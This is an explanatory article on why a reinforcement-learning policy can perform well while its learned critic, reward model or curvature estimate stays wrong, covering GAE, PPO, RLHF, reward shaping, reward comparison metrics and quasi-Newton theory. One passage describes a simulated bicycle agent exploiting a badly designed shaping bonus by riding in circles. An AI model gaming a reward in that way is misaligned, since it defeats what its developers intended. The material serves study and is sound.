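# Can a policy succeed while its learned critic or reward model stays wrong?

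## Policies, critics, reward models and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, controllers for simulated robots and, since about 2019, language models. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. Most systems also have one or more learned estimators, at least during training. A critic predicts how much reward is still to come. A reward model scores outputs as a stand-in for human preference. A world model predicts what will happen after an action. Quasi-Newton methods in numerical optimization use something similar, a matrix that estimates how a function curves and is updated as the method runs. This estimate helps set the direction and length of each step.

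A policy trained with a badly wrong learned estimator, such as a critic or reward model, can still do its task well. How that happens depends mostly on what the estimator is used for.

### Rewards, returns and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The environment determines how fast the room warms and cools, and the policy can't control this.

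The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that stays in range forever earns a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

A policy has two value functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the system takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose that in a cold room Q is 8 for switching the heater on and 6 for leaving it off, and that the policy chooses each with equal probability. Then V is 7, and the advantages are +1 and −1. All these quantities depend on the policy. A better policy for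 the same room has a higher V, so the values a critic has to learn change as the policy improves.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward usually comes once, for the finished answer. Developers usually set γ to 1 because they care about the quality of the whole answer. Some methods treat the entire answer as one action.

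### How a policy learns from advantages

A policy gradient method makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In symbols, with J for the policy's expected return and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

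The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so training needs an estimate of it. The simplest candidate is the return that followed the action. It is right on average but noisy, because one action's effect mixes with the effects of all the others, and the noise grows with the length of the task. Subtracting a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action, removes part of the noise, and a critic's V(s) makes a good baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a way to remove more of it by also letting the critic's predictions replace some of the real rewards. The building block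 is the temporal-difference residual, which compares the critic's prediction before an action with the reward plus the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from time t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one real reward and relies on the critic for the rest of the future. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the real return minus V(s). Lower values of λ reduce noise but introduce bias when the critic is wrong. Bias is the worse problem because more samples average out noise but don't correct a biased gradient, which can lead training to a poor solution.

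*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 as the standard setting for language models. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, writes out GAE for an answer that earns a single reward at its end. For a token n steps before the end, the real reward has weight λⁿ, and the critic's predictions at later tokens make up the remaining 1 − λⁿ. With λ = 0.95, the reward's weight is about 60% ten tokens from the end and 0.6% a hundred tokens from the end, so nearly all of the learning signal early in a long answer comes through the critic. The *Guide* justifies the setting by saying that the critic becomes accurate after initial training, a claim that can be tested by measurement.

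Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm that uses such estimates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes how PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates the advantages, and takes several gradient steps on that batch. To keep those steps from going too far, PPO uses clipping, which removes any incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one beyond 1 ± ε, with ε typically 0.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. The critic learns alongside the policy by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and a target computed from the same experience.

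### Training language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model r to fit the comparisons. The usual preference model assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO or a similar algorithm updates the language model. A penalty on its distance from the starting model limits how far it drifts to raise its score. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training became the template, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

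Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. Training may still involve a learned critic. The paper on the open model Tülu 3, which introduced the name RLVR, used PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy.

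Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, removes the critic. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. According to Lambert, GRPO saves the memory that a second large network would take and avoids the problem of training a good critic from a language model, for which there is no established best practice. A model trained with GRPO on verifiable rewards has neither a learned critic nor a learned reward model that could be wrong.

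### Four jobs for an estimator

A critic affects the policy least when it serves only as a baseline, with its estimate V(s) subtracted from the return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that at λ = 1 even an inaccurate V does not bias the gradient, because the effect of the subtraction averages to zero over the policy's actions. A poor baseline makes learning slower and less steady, but it does not change what the policy learns on average.

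The critic can also supply training targets, in place of rewards that the system has not yet collected. The name for this is bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto, in a textbook passage that the lecture slides *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* quote, reserve the word "critic" for a value function in this role, since "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias". Common usage is looser and covers baselines too. *SeeUPO* (2026) puts a ceiling on the resulting bias in the advantage estimate. The ceiling is proportional to the critic's largest error, with a factor of

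$$C(\gamma, \lambda) = \frac{1 + \gamma - 2\gamma\lambda}{1 - \gamma\lambda}$$

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.99 at λ = 0, about 1.83 at λ = 0.95, and 1 at λ = 1. The critic's error as a baseline contributes 1 to the factor in each case, but it drops out of the gradient, so only the excess over 1 can bias the gradient. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the factor is 2 for every λ below 1, so raising λ from 0 to 0.95 does not lower it. These factors describe the worst case, and the actual bias can be much smaller because errors that differ in sign from state to state partly offset each other.

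An estimator can also be the policy's objective. In soft actor-critic and deterministic policy gradient methods, which are common in robot control, the critic learns Q(s, a), and each policy update raises Q at the actions the policy chooses. Real rewards affect the policy only through the critic. If the critic overrates actions near the current choice, the policy "follows that error directly" (Liu, *Actor-Critic Methods*). A common safeguard is to train two critics and use the lower of their predictions when computing targets. The reward model is likewise the objective in RLHF, where a penalty on distance from the starting model is used partly to limit the damage from the reward model's errors. The same RLHF run can also use a critic as a baseline and source of targets. InstructGPT's developers initialized their critic from a copy of the reward model.

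Finally, an estimator can choose actions after training is over. A typical planner runs many candidate sequences of actions through a world model and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the resulting state. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler version for language models, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one to show. A reward model that scores individual reasoning steps can also guide a search by cutting off unpromising lines of reasoning early.

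Developers normally discard a PPO critic after training, because the policy can act without it. From then on, the critic's errors matter only through their effect on what the policy learned. A planner, however, has to keep its estimators because it uses them in every decision.

How much estimator error a policy can tolerate depends on how the estimator is used. If an estimator greatly overrates one bad outcome, using it as a baseline adds noise to the updates for actions taken in that situation. Using it as a source of targets inflates the advantage of actions that lead there, until real rewards correct the critic. Using it as the training objective rewards the policy for reaching the bad outcome, and harder optimization makes this worse. Using it to select what the system does can lead the system there whenever the outcome is within reach, with no further training to correct the error.

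### Three inferences

People often draw conclusions about a trained system's estimator from its policy, or about the policy from the estimator. They may infer from a successful policy that the estimator is correct. For example, if a robot walks, they conclude that the critic that helped train it must predict returns well. They may also infer from a good-looking estimator that the policy is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intended. If a reward model ranks honest answers above flattering ones, they conclude that the language model trained against it must be honest. Finally, they may infer from a wrong estimator that the policy is misaligned. If a critic gives a high value to some harmful outcome, they conclude that the policy must be aiming for it.

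## Ways an estimator can be wrong, and which of them matter

An estimator can be wrong in at least five ways, some of which do a policy no harm. All three inferences assume that being wrong is a single property.

### Five kinds of error

An estimator has the wrong level when its numbers are too high, too low or on the wrong scale but still put the options in the right order. If a critic adds 1,000 to the value of every action, its value error is large, but a policy that only compares actions will make the same choices. This holds only if all the options share the error. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 and another to a state worth 8. If the critic overestimates only the second state and values it at 11, the worse action looks better.

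An estimator has the wrong order when it rates a worse option above a better one. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly, measures how common these mistakes are but not how much harm each one does.

An estimator can also have the wrong slope. Slope matters when a system improves its actions by taking small steps uphill on the estimator, as soft actor-critic does. Suppose the true value of a motor setting a is simply a, and the critic's estimate is a + 0.01 sin(1000a). The critic is never off by more than 0.01, and it correctly orders any two settings more than 0.02 apart. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000a), which is negative at about 47% of settings. At those settings, a small enough step uphill on the critic lowers the true value. The estimate a + 1000 has an error 100,000 times as large but the right slope everywhere. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer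 Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found slope errors in real training runs on simulated robots. They studied the surrogate objective, the function that PPO climbs in place of the true reward. Late in training, changes to the policy that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With PPO, this happened even with far more samples than usual. A method that moves in only a few directions needs accuracy only along those directions, which is part of why quasi-Newton methods can work with a wrong curvature matrix.

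Some errors affect only situations that the system never meets. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a system whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The system goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Whether such an error stays hidden depends partly on the training method. In offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, a cautious algorithm avoids situations missing from the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward then only has to rank correctly the policies that stay within the data. A system that explores during training needs a reward that is correct in more situations, because it can reach the ones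 where the reward is wrong.

Finally, an estimator can accurately predict the wrong quantity. Ilyas and colleagues found that the critic of a simulated walking robot came close to its training target on new data but was off by about 50% from the policy's actual returns. That target was the critic's own previous prediction plus an advantage estimate, which also relied on the critic. Similarly, a reward model may accurately predict which answer people will prefer, even though people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. A world model can have the opposite fault, mispredicting details of the next state while giving the right value for every plan.

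### Small errors that change the decision

Suppose three actions have true values of 10, 8 and 3. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. The table shows which action it picks under three sets of estimates.

| Estimates | Largest error | Pairs in the right order | Action taken | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, −5 | 40 | 3 of 3 | first | 0 |
| 8.9, 9.1, 3 | 1.1 | 2 of 3 | second | 2 |
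| 10, 3, 8 | 5 | 2 of 3 | first | 0 |

The only estimates that make the policy worse are the ones with the smallest error. Ranking accuracy doesn't show which estimates do this either, since the second and third rows have the same score. The mistake in the third row concerns two actions that a greedy policy doesn't take, but it would matter if the first action became unavailable, as in the example from Gleave and colleagues.

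There is still a limit to what a small error can do. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived it for greedy policies. Let Q\* be the action values under the best possible policy, and suppose that no estimate Q̂ is off by more than e. In some state, let a be the best action and b the action that the greedy policy takes. The policy takes b only if Q̂(b) is at least Q̂(a), so

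$$Q^*(a) - e \;\le\; \hat Q(a) \;\le\; \hat Q(b) \;\le\; Q^*(b) + e$$

and therefore Q\*(a) − Q\*(b) ≤ 2e. One wrong choice costs at most 2e. The policy may make another at the next step, and the one after that, with each later loss discounted by a further factor of γ. The total is at most

$$2e + \gamma\, 2e + \gamma^2\, 2e + \dots = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

By the same inequality, errors of up to e can't reverse the order of the best and second-best actions if their true values differ by more than 2e. If this is true in every state, the greedy policy is optimal and the loss is zero, even if the individual estimates are wrong. In the table, the best action leads by 2, so errors below 1 can't change the choice, but errors of 1.1 can.

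When the critic estimates the values of states instead of actions, and the rewards and the effects of actions are known, the bound is slightly tighter, 2γe/(1 − γ). It still allows large losses over long horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a 1% value error that could cause a loss of up to 198%, which corresponds to γ = 0.99.

### The action gap

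Actual losses can be far below the bound. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a system repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the system permanently to a bad state, while abstaining gives no reward. Abstaining is better overall by a tiny amount ε, which is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. An estimate that is off by ε can produce the worst possible policy, which always eats. That policy loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.98ε with γ = 0.99, while the general bound allows 200ε.

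A critic easily confuses two actions of nearly equal value, but choosing the worse one loses little reward, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out. The critic is unlikely to confuse actions whose values are far apart, though that mistake would lose much more. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does the most damage when the gap between the actions' values is about as large as the noise. Errors that spread from state to state are an exception. If a critic badly overrates a whole region of states, an action that leads there can look best even though its true value is far lower.

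In 2011, Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used the gap to explain something that practitioners had often seen: systems performing almost optimally while their value estimates were still far from correct. The analysis describes an environment by a number ζ ≥ 0, which is larger when states with small but nonzero gaps are rarer. For a largest value error e, the average loss is then at most proportional to

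$$e^{\,1+\zeta}$$

Halving the error halves this bound when ζ = 0 and cuts it to a quarter when ζ = 1. A critic can therefore stop limiting performance well before it becomes accurate, provided that near-ties between actions are rare in the states that matter.

Making some values deliberately wrong can even help. Bellemare and colleagues changed the rule for updating action values so that it lowered the values of inferior actions but kept the best action best. The learned values of inferior actions no longer matched Q\*, but the wider gaps meant that other errors had to be larger to change which action ranked first. In a simulated bicycle-riding task, policies trained with the new rule learned to balance and reach the goal earlier than those trained with the standard rule, which at first rode in circles. On 60 Atari games, changing only this rule in DQN, a game-playing program, clearly improved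 its scores.

Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little value and still fail at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and γ is 0.9, reaching the goal is worth about 0.00003 at the start. A policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much, and a very small error in the value estimates is enough to produce such a policy.

### Why a bad baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

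A greedy policy depends on the order of the critic's estimates, but the expected policy gradient doesn't depend on the baseline at all. To see why, take one state s and a baseline b(s). Subtracting it from the return subtracts the following term from the expected gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; b(s)\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

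The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, so the probabilities cancel. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If the baseline depended on the action, it could not move outside the sum, and the result would generally not be zero.

A two-action example shows what a bad baseline changes. The policy chooses each action half the time. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The policy computes its probabilities from two adjustable numbers called logits. The derivative of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the first logit is +0.5 when the policy takes the first action and −0.5 when it takes the second. The sampled gradient for that logit is this derivative times (reward − baseline).

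With a baseline of 0.5, which is the correct average reward, the sampled gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after the first action and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 after the second. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0. With a baseline of 100, the two results are −49.5 and +50. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 49.75. Each trial of the better action now makes that action less likely, and the policy improves on average only because each trial of the worse action pushes slightly harder the other way. It takes about 40,000 trials for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the signal.

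The guarantee applies to the average of the plain policy gradient. PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so after the first step on a batch, a bad baseline can change which samples PPO clips and therefore change the average update.

### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Rewards also have features that make no difference to the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves all comparisons as they were. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a much larger set of changes is just as harmless. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential. For each move from state s to state s′, add the reward

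$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping, the positive term added to the reward at each step cancels the negative term added at the next, once discounting is included. Over an endless path with γ below 1 and a bounded potential Φ, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can change this sum. Every action value in a state s shifts by −Φ(s), so the order of the actions, the gaps between their values and the advantages all stay the same.

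Developers use shaping bonuses to guide learning, but these can go wrong when the bonus isn't derived from a potential function. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at a goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. If the step back also loses the 3 that the step forward earned, as a potential function requires, the round trip earns −2. The same problem arose in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward its goal without penalizing it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius.

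Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward except positive scaling can make the best policy worse unless one assumes more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the main result to work by Porteus in 1975.

Shaping can change values drastically without changing the best policy. Klassen notes that if Φ is the optimal value function of the original task, the optimal value in the shaped task is 0 in every state. So you can't tell from the level of a state's value what a policy will do there.

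If a critic overrates each state s by err(s), every temporal-difference residual gains the term γ err(s′) − err(s), which is a shaping reward with the error as its potential. In GAE with λ = 1, these terms cancel along the path and leave only −err(s), which acts as a baseline. At lower values of λ, they cancel only partly. In a related result, Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its action values.

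### What data can reveal about a reward

If different rewards lead to the same behavior, we can't tell them apart by observing that behavior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far this ambiguity extends for different kinds of data. They treat each kind of data as a function f of the true reward R. Even with unlimited data, a learner that fits perfectly can still learn any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if all of these rewards give the same result when used for it.

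The table lists several of their results for a fixed environment. In these results, demonstrators' mistakes become less likely as they become more serious, following an exact formula. The noisy comparisons follow the preference model that RLHF usually assumes.

| What the learner observes | What it can't determine |
|---|---|
| Action values of a known policy | How the reward for an action is divided among its possible next states |
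| Action probabilities of an imperfect demonstrator | The same division, plus any potential-based shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behavior of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of such stretches | The scale of the reward, the rewards of impossible transitions and, in some environments, more |

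Perfect demonstrations reveal less than imperfect ones because they never show how bad the rejected actions are. Noise makes comparisons more informative for the same reason. Under the usual preference model, a person prefers the better option 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. The size of the difference can therefore be inferred from these frequencies, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and a learned reward puts them at 0, 9 and 10. Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. But a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5 under either reward, which is better than the middle outcome under the true reward and worse under the learned one.

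Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy if the policy will run in the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception. These are best-case results, because they assume unlimited data and people who behave exactly as modeled.

Errors in a learned reward can do much more harm when the environment changes. Suppose that during training an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both states have the same average as rewards of 101 for the first and −99 for the second, so observing behavior can't show which pair is right. If the action always leads to the second state after deployment, it earns 1 under the first pair and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the environment's response to an action has changed, the learned reward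 for that action can have any value. Their result covers any data that could be computed from action values, including demonstrations. It assumes that the reward can vary with the next state, as rewards often do.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the numerical difference between a learned reward and the true one is a poor way to compare them. Multiplying a reward by a million creates a huge difference but leaves the order of all policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.000001 and by −0.000001 gives two rewards that are almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

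Training a policy on the learned reward and observing it is expensive, and failure may be the training algorithm's fault. Success is also weak evidence, since the reward that ranks A, C, B would pass the test as long as A is available. Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct comparison called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step puts each reward into a standard form that removes shaping:

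$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential added to R(s, a, s′) also appears in the average, with the opposite sign, and cancels out. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a broad collection of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

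$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. A small distance limits how much a policy that is optimal for one reward can lose under the other. This limit is useful only if the collection of transitions covers what the two policies do.

EPIC draws states at random, so it also scores transitions that can't occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about how the environment works to avoid many of these transitions.

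STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes shaping and also any redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves the average unchanged. It then rescales the rewards to a common size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that switching to a policy the learned reward rates at least as high can lower the true reward by only a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, while a large distance guarantees that some such switch lowers it by a large fraction. EPIC has neither guarantee when loss is measured this way.

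In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance between rewards is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards as expected, with a random reward at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71.

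STARC is also stricter than success at a single task requires. The reward that ranks A, C, B has a positive STARC distance from the user's reward, because some policies that favor C over B score too well under it. A system trained on that reward still goes to A as long as A is available.

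## Quasi-Newton optimization: good steps from a wrong curvature matrix

A quasi-Newton method searches for the minimum of a function f of n variables using an estimate of f's matrix of curvatures. The method can succeed even if this estimate stays badly wrong, and a theorem gives the exact condition for when it does.

### From Newton's method to BFGS

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of f along each variable. The Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Newton's method replaces f near the current point with a quadratic function that has the same gradient and Hessian, then jumps to the point where that function's gradient is zero:

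$$x_{k+1} = x_k - H(x_k)^{-1}\,\nabla f(x_k)$$

If f is quadratic and curves upward in every direction, a single step reaches its minimum. For other smooth functions, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the method is close to a minimum. The drawback is that every step requires computing all the second derivatives and solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations.

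Quasi-Newton methods use an estimate B in place of H and build it from gradients alone. According to *Quasi-Newton Methods*, a chapter in Nocedal and Wright's textbook, the physicist W. C. Davidon devised the first such method in the 1950s because the computer kept crashing before a long calculation could finish. Let s be the last step and y the change in the gradient that it produced. The new matrix has to reproduce that change:

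$$B_{k+1}\, s_k = y_k$$

This is the secant equation. With one variable, it determines B as y/s, but with 100 variables, it gives only 100 equations for the 5,050 independent entries of a symmetric matrix. Most methods choose the solution closest to the old matrix, and they differ in how they measure closeness. *Approximating Higher-Order Derivative Tensors Using Secant Updates* (Welzel and Hauser, 2023) shows that the simplest version leaves the estimated curvature unchanged in every direction at right angles to the step.

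The most popular rule is BFGS, which takes its name from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It keeps the inverse of the matrix as close as possible to the old inverse, in a weighted measure, which leads to

$$B_{k+1} = B_k - \frac{u_k u_k^{\top}}{u_k^{\top} s_k} + \frac{y_k y_k^{\top}}{y_k^{\top} s_k}, \qquad u_k = B_k s_k$$

Here u is the change in the gradient that the old matrix predicted for the step. The second term removes the old curvature along the step, and the third adds the newly measured curvature. The number of operations per step falls to the order of n². On Rosenbrock's function, a standard test with a curved valley, BFGS took 34 iterations and Newton's method took 21. Steepest descent, which follows the gradient without a curvature matrix, took 5,264.

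### A matrix that is wrong by a factor of 100

The function f(x, y) = (x² + 100y²)/2 has its minimum at (0, 0). Its gradient is (x, 100y), and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. If the method starts at (1, 0) with the identity matrix as B, the estimated curvature is 1 in both directions.

The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so the step is (−1, 0), which lands exactly on the minimum. The gradient also changes by (−1, 0), as B predicted, so the second and third terms in the BFGS formula cancel and B stays the same. The run reaches the minimum in one step, but the estimate of the second curvature is still 1 instead of 100.

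From (0, 1), the same matrix gives a terrible step. The gradient there is (0, 100), so the step is (0, −100), which lands at (0, −99) and raises f from 50 to 490,050. But this step reveals the missing curvature. The gradient changes by 10,000 over a distance of 100, so BFGS sets the second entry to 100, and the next step goes straight to the minimum.

### The Dennis–Moré theorem

Dennis and Moré (1974), in *A Characterization of Superlinear Convergence and Its Application to Quasi-Newton Methods*, showed which errors in the matrix keep a method from converging superlinearly. Superlinear convergence means that the distance to the solution shrinks at each step by a factor that itself goes to zero. A method that halves the distance at every step converges only linearly.

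The theorem assumes that the gradient is differentiable around a point x\*, and that the Hessian is continuous at x\* and has an inverse there. The method takes full steps, s = −B⁻¹∇f, with matrices that all have inverses, and its points converge to x\*. Write H\* for the Hessian at x\*. Then the convergence is superlinear and the gradient at x\* is zero if and only if

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{\lVert (B_k - H^*)\, s_k \rVert}{\lVert s_k \rVert} = 0$$

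The matrix error B − H\* matters only through its product with the step. In the first run above, the error is 0 in the first direction and 99 in the second. The step lies entirely in the first direction, so the product is zero.

The proof is short. Because the step satisfies B s = −∇f(x_k), the numerator can be split in two:

$$(B_k - H^*)\, s_k = \big(y_k - H^* s_k\big) - \nabla f(x_{k+1})$$

The expression in brackets becomes negligible compared with the step, because near x\* the change in the gradient is almost exactly H\* times the step. The condition therefore holds if and only if the gradient after the step becomes tiny relative to the step's length. Near a solution, the size of the gradient is roughly proportional to the distance from the solution, so the condition means that each step covers nearly all of the remaining distance, which is superlinear convergence.

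The condition can also be stated in terms of quantities that a program can measure without knowing the true Hessian. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part II*, show that, under mild assumptions, it is equivalent to requiring that the difference between the gradient change the matrix predicted for a step and the change that occurred, divided by the step's length, goes to zero.

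The theorem assumes that the method converges. Guarantees of fast convergence often require stronger assumptions. Jin and Mokhtari (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Superlinear Convergence of Standard Quasi-Newton Methods*, proved an explicit rate of (1/k)^(k/2) after k steps for BFGS and related methods, but only when the method starts near the solution with a fairly accurate initial matrix.

Why should a method meet the condition if its matrix may stay wrong? Griewank (2012), in *Broyden Updating, the Good and the Bad!*, gives the argument for Broyden's method, a relative of BFGS that solves systems of equations. For linear equations with true matrix A, let C_j be the correction that the method makes to its estimate at step j, and measure matrices by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Then

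$$\sum_j \lVert C_j \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert B_0 - A \rVert^2$$

Each correction is at least as large as the error it repairs divided by the step length. The corrections have a finite total, so large errors along the steps must eventually stop. In the two-variable example the total is 99², or 9,801. The run from (1, 0) uses none of it, and the run from (0, 1) uses all of it in one step. The argument fails with infinitely many dimensions, because a method can keep moving in new directions in which its matrix is wrong. Griewank cites an example in which Broyden's method then converges only linearly or not at all.

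### Runs that converge while the matrix does not

The matrix has little chance to improve in a one-step run, but it can stay just as wrong in a longer one. Dennis and Moré published a construction by M. J. D. Powell that shows this for any number of steps. One variable appears in f only through its own square and starts at its best value, zero. The initial matrix has no entries linking this variable to the others. The slope of f along the variable is then zero at every step, so the method never moves along it and never changes its row and column of the matrix. This holds for BFGS and a large class of similar rules.

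The table shows BFGS with full steps on a small example, f(x, y) = x²/2 + x³/6 + 50y², starting at (1, 0) with the identity as the initial curvature matrix. Near the minimum at (0, 0), the true curvatures are again 1 and 100.

| Step | x | Distance as a share of the previous one | Estimated first curvature (true value 1) | Estimated second curvature (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
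| 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.0082 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.00030 | 0.037 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0000013 | 0.0041 | 0.9998 | 1 |

The first estimate approaches the true value and the convergence is superlinear, as the theorem requires. The second estimate never moves.

Researchers once widely believed that superlinear convergence required the approximate curvature matrices to converge to the true Hessian. Griewank recalls that the proof to the contrary caused "some consternation" among referees, and notes that in theory the matrices may circle the Hessian forever without settling. In 1983, Ge and Powell showed that the matrices from BFGS and its predecessor DFP converge when the method takes full steps on a quadratic function that curves upward in every direction. *Convergence of quasi-Newton matrices generated by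 the symmetric rank one update* (Conn, Gould and Toint, 1991) reports this result and adds that the limit need not be the Hessian; Ge and Powell gave an example where the two differ.

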